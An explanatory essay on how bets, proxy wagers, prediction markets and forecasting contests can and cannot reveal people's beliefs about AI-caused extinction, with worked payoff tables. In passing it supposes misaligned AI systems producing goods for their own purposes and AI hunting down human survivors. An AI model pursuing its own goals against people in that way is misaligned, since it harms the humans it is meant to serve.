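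### What accepting or refusing shows

Several other people offered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms, including one willing to bet up to six figures. At least one of them said they were concerned about AI but didn't expect it to kill everyone by the end of 2027. Their interest shows that they thought a 21% return was generous and Colbourn was fairly trustworthy, not that they thought the risk of extinction was negligible. Similarly, an optimist who refuses such a bet may doubt that the pessimist will pay them back.

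A pessimist's acceptance of the bet is evidence that they assign a high probability to doom, provided they have no cheaper way to borrow, don't expect high returns, intend to repay and gain nothing from publicity. Colbourn roughly met the first condition. He said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and could become more expensive. But he also said that he expected high returns and gained something from the publicity.

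Caplan sees more significance in refusals. He wrote in 2026 that nobody except Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him since Yudkowsky, and that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks pessimists would obviously borrow this way if they took their own view seriously. But most people who worry about AI extinction don't think it is more likely than not within four years, so they would expect to lose money on his terms.

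The terms have to match the belief. For a four-year bet, and with *r* at 2%, these are the most that a pessimist should agree to repay for every $100 received:

| Chance of doom within four years | Highest repayment, after inflation | Yearly real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $108 | 2.0% |
| 1% | $109 | 2.3% |
| 10% | $120 | 4.7% |
| 50% | $216 | 21% |
| 90% | $1,082 | 81% |

Refusing a bet that requires repaying $200 shows at most that a person puts the chance of doom below 46%. That would cast doubt on a public estimate of 90%, unless the person can borrow more cheaply or has no use for the money, but it is consistent with an estimate of 30%.

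Very long odds make interest matter less. A commenter under Caplan's post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Even if Yudkowsky could earn 5% a year and had to pay after 30 years, he would need to think his chance of paying was below about 4%. Accepting those terms suggests a strong belief, but not necessarily in doom, because someone who thought superintelligence was impossible would also have taken the $10.

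Bets reveal much less about moderate beliefs. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of doom within four years should agree to repay only $12 more per $100 than a person who thinks there is none. An optimist who thought a borrower had a 10% chance of defaulting would want the same extra $12, whatever the borrower believed about AI.

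## Bets on signs other than extinction

Proxy bets avoid the difficulties of paying upfront because they settle on events people would live to see, such as explosive economic growth, a milestone in AI research or a new law. Inferring beliefs about extinction from these bets requires knowing how people think the events are connected to it.

### Feast or famine

Caplan has a bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, gives these terms:

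- Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it.
- Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.
- Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output passed either limit.
- The loser pays, adjusted for inflation, and concedes publicly within three months of a clear result.
- If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, no money changes hands, but a backup judge still names a winner.

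Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year it would not double. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Caplan and Karnofsky can bet on how much AI will matter without agreeing on whether it will be good or bad, because Karnofsky wins at either extreme. For the same reason, a win for Karnofsky would not by itself show whether AI was dangerous, just as a high interest rate could mean that people expect either extinction or abundance. Even a "feast" might not benefit anyone. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might miss. Karnofsky's example of such production is misaligned AI systems making huge quantities of things for their own purposes while leaving humans alone.

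Extinction would kill both Karnofsky and Caplan, so no money would change hands. Karnofsky's acceptance of the bet therefore depends only on how likely he thinks each outcome is if they both survive, and we can't infer from it how likely he thinks extinction is.

### Wagers on what AI can do

Other proxy bets concern the technology instead of the economy. In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached in time. Three were high scores on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The others were a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an extremely large or expensive training run, a robot that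 could reliably handle the dishes, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and three to one in their favour for 2030. Each version had one taker. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both well before the first deadline. Barnett later wrote that making the bet had been "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AI to develop slowly.

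The concessions show that the two men had underestimated how fast AI would improve on the tests, but it is less clear what they show about danger. Barnett had said that there was a huge gap between doing well on a few tests and reshaping the economy. The odds also made the bet a poor test of the disagreement. At three to one, a taker needed to think there was at least a 75% chance of two or more milestones by 2030, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could refuse without contradiction. Barnett and Besiroglu could have made the offer while thinking that they would probably lose.

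The person whose post prompted the offer also did not expect most of the milestones to come first. This person thought AI could become dangerous by getting extremely good at writing software, even if robots and self-driving cars still worked badly, in which case a dishwashing robot would be a poor warning sign.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They took more care to agree on what the result would mean. In December 2024 they chose ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of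 Marcus's choice. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's interim forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

At those odds, Brundage must be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, whereas Marcus could accept if he thought his own chance was 10%. Marcus and Brundage therefore ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Even Brundage's side is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity.

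### Growth bets and the value of winning

In the largest of these bets, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Moll (Moll 2026, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound after a recession doesn't count. The stakes rise with inflation, and no third party holds the money. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine.

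Moll gives 20% as the implied probability of explosive growth, since MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4. That is right only if a dollar is worth as much to the winners in a boom as it would be otherwise. If *m* is its relative worth in a boom, both sides break even at a probability of

*1 ÷ (1 + 4m)*

| Worth of an extra dollar in a boom, compared with no boom | Break-even probability of a boom |
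|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| A tenth | 71% |

If both sides thought a dollar would be worth 75% less in a boom, someone who gave the boom a 40% chance should bet against it. The distortion is probably smaller in this bet, because it settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. If *σ* is 1, being 15% richer lowers the value of a dollar by only 13%, which moves the break-even probability to 22%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value also depends on whether such work is still useful by then.

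The problem is worse for bets on larger and later booms. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Caplan and Barnett, who by mid-2023 was betting on dramatic change. Barnett wins if world output rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan would then owe him the value at that time of $2,000 of US shares bought in July 2023, because $2,000 itself would be trivial after such a boom. Otherwise, Barnett would owe Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. This protects the winner if share prices keep up with incomes, which they might not do if *σ* is above 1. In Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance.

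Karnofsky's two ways of winning, a quadrupling of the world economy and a halving, differ even more in value. Suppose *σ* is 1, his spending keeps pace with the world economy, and ordinary growth is 3% a year. Compared with today, an extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him after a quadrupling, 55% as much after ordinary growth and twice as much after a halving. He would break even if he gave a quadrupling a 31% chance and ruled out a halving, or if he gave a halving a 5% chance and ruled out a quadrupling.

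### Securities tied to GDP

A government could offer a similar bet to everyone by selling a security whose payments rise and fall with GDP. When Argentina restructured its debt in 2005 and Greece did so in 2012, they gave creditors securities that paid extra if growth was high enough. The prices of such securities depend heavily on how likely the government is to pay. The US Treasury sells nothing similar.

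If it did, the price could help to tell hope of a boom from fear of extinction. Imagine a real bond that pays $1 in 20 years, and a second security that pays $1 multiplied by the growth of real GDP over the same period. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and consumption growing as fast as GDP, they would cost:

| What investors expect | Ordinary real bond | GDP-linked security |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth a year | 55 cents | 82 cents |
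| 10% growth a year | 12 cents | 82 cents |
| 2% growth and a 20% chance of extinction | 44 cents | 66 cents |

As with land, hope of a boom lowers only the bond's price, while fear of extinction lowers both prices. This comparison is cleaner because it doesn't depend on whether AI makes land scarce. But if *σ* is 2, hope of a boom also lowers both prices, as it does with shares.

### Betting on protective policies

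Another proposal is to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or a US-China agreement on frontier AI. A pessimist who bets that the policy will pass loses money mainly in futures where they expect to die soon anyway, and wins in futures where they expect to live. The other bettor doesn't need a view about extinction, only about whether the policy will pass.

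Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that extinction is 10% likely with it and 60% likely without it. A dollar left in the bank has a 50% chance of being useful to them, which is their overall chance of survival. A ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes has an 18% chance of being useful (20% × 90%). They should be willing to pay up to 36 cents of their savings for it (18% / 50%), although they think it has only a 20% chance of paying. If enough people did this, they would push the price above the probability of a moratorium. The same bias can affect any market contract correlated with extinction.

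The advantage disappears if the pessimist would otherwise have spent the money now. They are certain to enjoy a dollar spent today, so the ticket is worth at most 18 cents to them. Pessimists who want money for safety work may also find it most useful when a good policy narrowly fails and there is still something to fight for, rather than when the policy passes. A $100 bet on a moratorium also ties up money that could have gone to campaigning for one, and gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to oppose it.

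A moratorium might even be a bad sign. Governments might pass one only after a frightening accident, and its passing would then be evidence that AI was more dangerous than people had thought.

### From a proxy to the chance of doom

To get from a proxy to extinction, an observer needs two more probabilities:

*chance of doom = (chance of proxy × chance of doom if it happens) + (chance of no proxy × chance of doom if it doesn't)*

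Suppose a market gives explosive growth a 40% chance, and an observer thinks extinction is 50% likely with such growth and 5% likely without it. The implied chance of extinction is 23%, of which 20 percentage points come from the case with explosive growth and 3 from the case without it. If the observer thinks extinction is only 10% likely with explosive growth, that case contributes 4 points and the total falls to 7%. The observer has to supply the chance of extinction in each case, because the market gives only the chance of explosive growth.

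| Market's chance of the proxy | Doom 50% with it, 5% without | Doom 10% with it, 5% without | Doom 5% with it, 30% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6% | 25% |
| 40% | 23% | 7% | 20% |
| 60% | 32% | 8% | 15% |

The last column could describe a protective policy, but for some pessimists it also describes fast economic growth. Yudkowsky has said that it seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ends. Several years of very fast growth would mildly reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone suddenly, before it has done much for the economy.

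### Right for the wrong reasons

A proxy event can also happen even if the theory behind it is false. A nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI could halve world output and win Karnofsky $5,000. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) chose measures such as a collapse in Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Marcus gave Remmelt about a 4% chance of winning, and thought most of that chance came from flukes such as fraud at one company.

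Adding conditions can make this worse. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), deBoer proposed a bet that the US economy would stay recognisable for three years. He would win only if every condition held, including that real GDP stayed between 30% below and 35% above its starting level and that no official job category lost half its workers. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen agreed with deBoer on all the listed conditions except the one about jobs, because some categories are so small that one could easily shrink by half.

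Bets on AI exam results raise the same doubt. In January 2023 Barnett bet Caplan $500 that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent economics midterms by January 2029. An earlier model had just received a D on one of Caplan's midterms. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. In *AI Bet!*, one of Caplan's readers had already asked whether exam results mean anything, since AI systems may do well on exams without having the skills that jobs require.

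### Agreeing on the theory first

Proxy bets are most useful between two people who already agree on the conditional probabilities. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept that extinction is 50% likely if explosive growth happens and 5% likely if it doesn't. The optimist gives that growth a 10% chance and the pessimist gives it 70%, so their estimates of extinction are 9.5% and 36.5%. Because they disagree only about growth, both should estimate 50% if it arrives by the bet's deadline and 5% if it doesn't.

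If the optimist instead thinks extinction is 2% likely with explosive growth and 1% likely without it, losing the bet raises the optimist's estimate only from 1.1% to 2%. The pessimist wins the money, but their estimates are further apart than before.

Marcus and Brundage came closest to an agreement of this kind, but theirs was about what would count as general intelligence and included no probability of doom. Caplan and Karnofsky have agreed only on what would count as a dramatic change. If world output quadruples by 2044, Caplan will owe $5,000 and a public concession, but he could still believe without contradiction that AI is safe.

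## Prediction markets and forecasting contests on extinction

Anyone who bets on growth or a new law still has to work out what the result implies about extinction. A prediction market on extinction itself could remove that step. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. This works reasonably well for elections but fails for extinction.

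### What an extinction contract is worth

Suppose an exchange sells two contracts. "Yes" pays $1 if humanity dies out by the end of 2040, and "No" pays $1 in January 2041 if it hasn't. Nobody will be alive to collect on "Yes", so a buyer can profit only by selling it to someone else. "No" pays whenever its owner is alive to collect, so buying it is like putting money in a savings account.

If a bank pays 4% a year, a deposit of 58 cents grows to $1 in 14 years. A trader who thinks extinction is impossible should therefore pay up to 58 cents for a "No" contract that pays $1 at the end of that period. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 30% should pay up to the same amount, because the contract and the deposit are equally useless if everyone dies. The second trader might prefer to spend the 58 cents now, but that is a reason to save less, not to choose the bank over the contract.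 An observer who read the price as a 58% chance of survival would report a 42% chance of extinction, which neither trader believes.

The long wait also stops sceptics from correcting a price that is too high. The two contracts together should cost about $1, so if "Yes" costs 20 cents, "No" costs 80. Someone certain that humanity will survive could buy "No" and make 25% in 14 years, but that is only 1.6% a year, and the bank pays more. At an interest rate of 4%, "Yes" has to cost more than the following amounts before it is worth betting against:

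| Years until the deadline | Deposit that grows to $1 | Price of "Yes" above which a sceptic profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 4 cents |
| 5 | 82 cents | 18 cents |
| 14 | 58 cents | 42 cents |
| 25 | 38 cents | 62 cents |
| 75 | 5 cents | 95 cents |

Some exchanges, including the American company Kalshi, pay interest on money tied up in bets. If they paid as much interest as a bank, sceptics would buy "No" at any price below $1, and the price of "Yes" would fall to zero. But pessimists would have the same reason to buy "No", so no one could infer anyone's beliefs from the price.

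### Contracts on events linked to extinction

The same problem distorts the price of any contract on an event that makes extinction more or less likely. It raises the value of the moratorium ticket described earlier and lowers the value of a contract on dangerous AI. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if someone has built human-level AI by then. Traders think there is a 50% chance of this and, if it is built, a 60% chance that it kills everyone before the contract pays. They see no other risk of extinction.

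Out of 100 equally likely futures, 50 have no human-level AI, 20 have it and people survive, and 30 end in extinction. Money is useless in those 30, whether the trader has put it into the contract or the bank. The contract pays in 20 of the other 70, so it is worth 29% as much as a deposit that will certainly grow to $1. Leaving out interest, its price is

*price = chance that the event happens and people survive ÷ chance that people survive*

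This is the probability of the event given survival, and it can be far from the probability of the event:

| Chance that human-level AI kills everyone | Chance of human-level AI by 2035 | Price of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 cents |
| 20% | 50% | 44 cents |
| 60% | 50% | 29 cents |
| 90% | 50% | 9 cents |

In principle, an observer could use this bias and a survey of the traders to measure their fear of extinction, but surveys about AI are nowhere near accurate enough. Suppose the surveyed traders gave human-level AI a 50% chance and the contract cost 29 cents. The observer would infer that they saw a 60% chance of human-level AI killing everyone if it arrived. But if the survey was slightly off and the traders really gave human-level AI a 40% chance, the same price would imply a 40% chance that it kills everyone.

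Real prices are probably less distorted than the table suggests. Traders who think AI is safe would buy at 29 cents and push the price back up towards 50, so the bias is large only if pessimists hold much of the money. The bias is also smaller if the contract pays as soon as someone builds the AI and the winners expect to have several years to spend the payout.

### Scoring rules

Forecasting contests usually score forecasters instead of having them trade contracts. They use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people the best score on average if they report what they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

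A forecaster who thinks an ordinary event has a 30% chance of happening does better on average by honestly reporting 30% than by reporting zero. Reporting 30% brings a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. Reporting zero brings a penalty of 1 if the event happens and none if it doesn't, which averages 0.30.

If the event is extinction, nobody is left to impose the penalty of 0.49 or 1. The honest forecaster still faces a penalty of 0.09 if people survive, while someone who reports zero faces none. Anyone who cares only about the score therefore does best by reporting zero, even if they think extinction is 99% likely.

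The temptation to shade a forecast is weak when the probability is small. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who put the risk at 3% or 0.4% have little to gain from it, because survival would be poor evidence about which of them was right. If humanity survives, the Brier score penalizes a 3% forecast by only 0.0009 points. Forecasters therefore probably don't lie about small risks to improve their scores, but the score also gives them no reason to think carefully about the difference between 3% and 0.4%.

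### Manifold and Metaculus

The two best-known public sites with questions about extinction do not use real money, at least for these questions. Manifold users trade with play money, and Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points.

Play money makes it easier to bet sincerely on extinction, because someone who buys "Yes" gives up no real money and may do it just to express an opinion. In its early years, Manifold also gave users automatic interest-free loans on their bets, so a bet lasting decades tied up less of their balance. A user sure that the world would end before 2030 could borrow to bet on markets that closed later and expect never to repay. But even with play money and loans, nobody can profit from a correct "Yes". A user who wants to climb the rankings should still buy "No", so the price depends on how many users care about the rankings and how many want to express an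 opinion.

Metaculus has the scoring problem instead, although questions about disasters with survivors partly avoid it. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in summer 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance to a catastrophe this century that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. By July 2023, their estimate had risen to 38%, and their estimate for such a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6% to 15%. The chance of extinction would be lower than these figures for catastrophe.

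In 2022, a separate group of skilled forecasters gave nearly the same catastrophe only a 9% chance. The blog suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about such risks. Without payments that depend on the outcome, forecasters have no financial incentive to close the gap between the two estimates.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, therefore proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two panels that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other panel's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay straight away, even if the question is about the year 2100.

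A forecaster who expects the other panel to research the question carefully should do the same, because careful people are likely to reach similar answers. But any shared answer earns the prize. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, though, the others have to do it too.

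Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method could fail and propose remedies. Forecasters might collude with a friend on the other panel, so the organisers should keep membership secret. They might also ignore something they know if they think the other panel doesn't know it. Large panels help with this, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

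To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities at the end of that month, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. They offered one group prizes for being closest to the truth, and a second group prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier contests. A control group entered a random draw for the same prizes.

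On the main measure, the two groups with accuracy prizes did equally well, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth. The superforecasters beat all three groups on the main measure, by more than either prize improved accuracy, so choosing good forecasters may matter more than designing a clever reward.

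These results are encouraging for questions like next month's oil price, where everyone expects a good panel to be close to the truth. People have much less reason to expect that on extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other panel's median to be 1%. Their best chance of winning the prize is to say 1%. If everyone on both panels believes the risk is 10% but thinks the others will say 1%, they will all say 1% and get paid. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from each other, but those records come from questions with known answers.

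### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction, and ratings of how insightful forecasters' explanations were. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants gave their own probabilities and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

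In the forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so there could be survivors, but they would be unlikely to settle forecasting prizes.

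The gap shows how much reciprocal scoring depends on who is on the panel. The best prediction of the AI experts' median is about eight times the best prediction of the superforecasters' median, although the actual risk is the same. The choice of experts also affected their median. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out.

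People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. People with better judgement may be less worried. But people also tend to assume that others think like them, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would predict the group's forecasts badly even if that estimate was right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the distant future. The researchers think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events.

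Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. That suggests the bonuses didn't push participants into false agreement, probably because the organisers paid for predictions of others' views separately from each person's own estimate. Because of that separation, participants' own estimates of extinction risk were essentially survey answers, which can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader of the announcement pointed out that, in the full report's survey of the public, estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower when people gave the risk as odds, such as one in a million, than when they gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of them were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

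A forecaster's record on settled questions is another substitute for the missing outcome. By 2025, the tournament had answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show which group to believe about extinction.

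### Surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers without favouring the majority, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People then earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

*score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)*

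The average is a geometric one. People also earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose people are asked whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing extinction this century. If 30% say yes, but the average prediction was that 15% would, everyone who said yes scores ln(2), or about 0.7. The 70% who said no score about −0.2, because the group expected 85% to say no. The minority earns more than the majority, which could not happen if the organisers paid people for agreeing with each other.

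The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone worried about AI will expect the worry to be more common than an unworried person would. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their honest answer is.

In their paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and others (2017) in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. A related technique can find the right answer even when the majority is wrong. For example, many Americans think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than the group predicted.

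An answer about extinction can be surprisingly common because a minority knows something or because a minority shares a mistake. The method scores both cases the same way, since it rewards people for reporting their opinion, whatever its basis. It also assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have learned, which is doubtful for AI. A campaign group could make almost any answer surprisingly common by recruiting its members to take part. And if everyone agrees to say no and predicts that everyone will say no, nobody gains by being the only one to answer honestly.

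### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the final forecast replaces the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, such as 1%, so nobody knows who will be last.
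3. The organisers pay most forecasters according to how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast.
4. The last few forecasters, perhaps ten, receive a flat fee.

Suppose the market gives extinction a 2% chance and a forecaster raises this to 8%. If the final forecast is 10%, the forecaster scores

*10% × ln(8 ÷ 2) + 90% × ln(92 ÷ 98) = 0.08*

If the final forecast is still 2%, the score is −0.03. The organisers can settle the market within weeks, so participants can collect any payout while they are alive.

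The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so they should be better informed than anyone before them. An honest forecaster has no reason to expect the final forecast to be higher or lower than their own. A forecaster might still try to mislead later ones, but the effect of a false forecast fades if enough people with independent information follow. Forecasters near the end get a flat fee because too few people follow them for this to happen.

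Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same background beliefs and each have some independent information. But people who disagree about AI extinction often start from different background beliefs, and many have read the same few books and blog posts. If 50 people in a row rely on the same mistaken argument, the last is no better informed than the first.

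The market also has bad equilibria. For example, every forecaster could repeat the same number, but then nobody would improve on the previous forecast and everyone would earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues think this makes forecasters less likely to settle on such an equilibrium, and they call for experiments to test how the design works in practice.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more critical of markets that settle on their own prices, calling them bubbles because the contract has no value apart from what other traders will pay. This criticism applies less to the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, which the review describes as closer to a sequence of forecasters predicting each other than to a true market. The review also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, which the organisers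 settled on the final prices because the studies took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the results, so its accuracy is not evidence of how a market performs when traders know that only prices matter.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests a similar method over a longer period, in which people bet now on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and know more. This works if the later bettors have a reason to be accurate, but those trading ordinary extinction contracts will have the same reasons to ignore the risk as traders today.

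### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed that people trade something they would want right up until a disaster, rather than bet on the disaster itself. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter hidden in a mine, with years of food and power, that houses about 80 people. Most would be experts in survival or in running the shelter, but 30 places would go to amateurs. Anyone could buy a ticket for one of these 30 places on a given future date and resell it later. If traders thought a disaster was likely around that date, the ticket's price should rise while they could still profit.

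Hanson also pairs each refuge with a resort that sells its own tickets. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he describes the resort as something like a cheap hotel, about as comfortable as the refuge but with little protection. Wealth, interest rates and the local economy should affect the prices of both tickets, so he proposes measuring danger by how many resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. He also suggests tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy. If a refuge ticket traded for fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders would be predicting that the policy made disaster less likely.

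Suppose a week in the hotel costs $1,000, there is a one in 10,000 chance of disaster that week, and the refuge raises a person's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. If people value their survival at $10 million, protection is worth an extra $500, and a refuge ticket should cost 1.5 hotel tickets. But the price would be the same if disaster were ten times as likely and the refuge a tenth as useful:

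| Chance of disaster that week | Extra chance of surviving in the refuge | Refuge price in hotel tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 points | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 1.0 |

The last row is the main problem for AI. A refuge might protect people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down survivors. If nobody expected the refuge to help, its tickets would cost the same as the hotel's, regardless of how likely extinction was. People might also value a life underground with 79 strangers at much less than $10 million.

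One reader of *Refuge Markets* objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. In the later post, Hanson considers a similar risk, that a refuge's operators might not honour valid tickets. He argues that prices would still be useful if ticket holders had a substantial chance of getting in, and that policy comparisons would be misleading only if traders expected the policy itself to affect that chance. He accepts that ticket sales would not pay for the refuges, so someone would have to subsidise them for the information and protection they provide.

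*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises the different objection that traders who overestimate the danger lose a little money every year, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until disaster strikes. If the true risk were 0.5% a year, traders who ignored it would have a 78% chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years, and by then they would own much of the money in the market. The post suggests markets on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon. Near misses happen often enough that traders would lose money for either mistake, but, like other observable substitutes, they don't show how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe.

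### US rules on event contracts

Hanson thought refuge tickets would avoid American gambling laws because they are contracts for a real service. Ordinary contracts on extinction would face more legal difficulty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that offer real-money contracts on events. An exchange can usually list a new contract by certifying that the contract follows the rules, but the CFTC can block contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it considers them against the public interest.

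The CFTC has become more permissive. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that it could not use these categories to block Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, because elections are neither gaming nor illegal. The commission dropped its appeal in 2025. In February 2026 it withdrew a proposal to ban contracts on elections, sports and several other subjects outright, and said it would write new rules. The older restrictions on war and terrorism stayed in place.

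A contract on extinction through nuclear war or a terrorist's engineered virus could therefore probably still be blocked. A contract on extinction through an AI accident fits the list less clearly, so an exchange might be able to offer it. Even without any legal restrictions, though, its price would not be informative, because traders would still value "No" like a bank deposit.

The law may be a greater obstacle for some of the fixes. Exchanges are allowed to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and a contract that pays according to the last trader's opinion might not meet that requirement. Researchers can avoid the problem by running a contest with prizes, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the amount people can win then depends on the organisers' budget.
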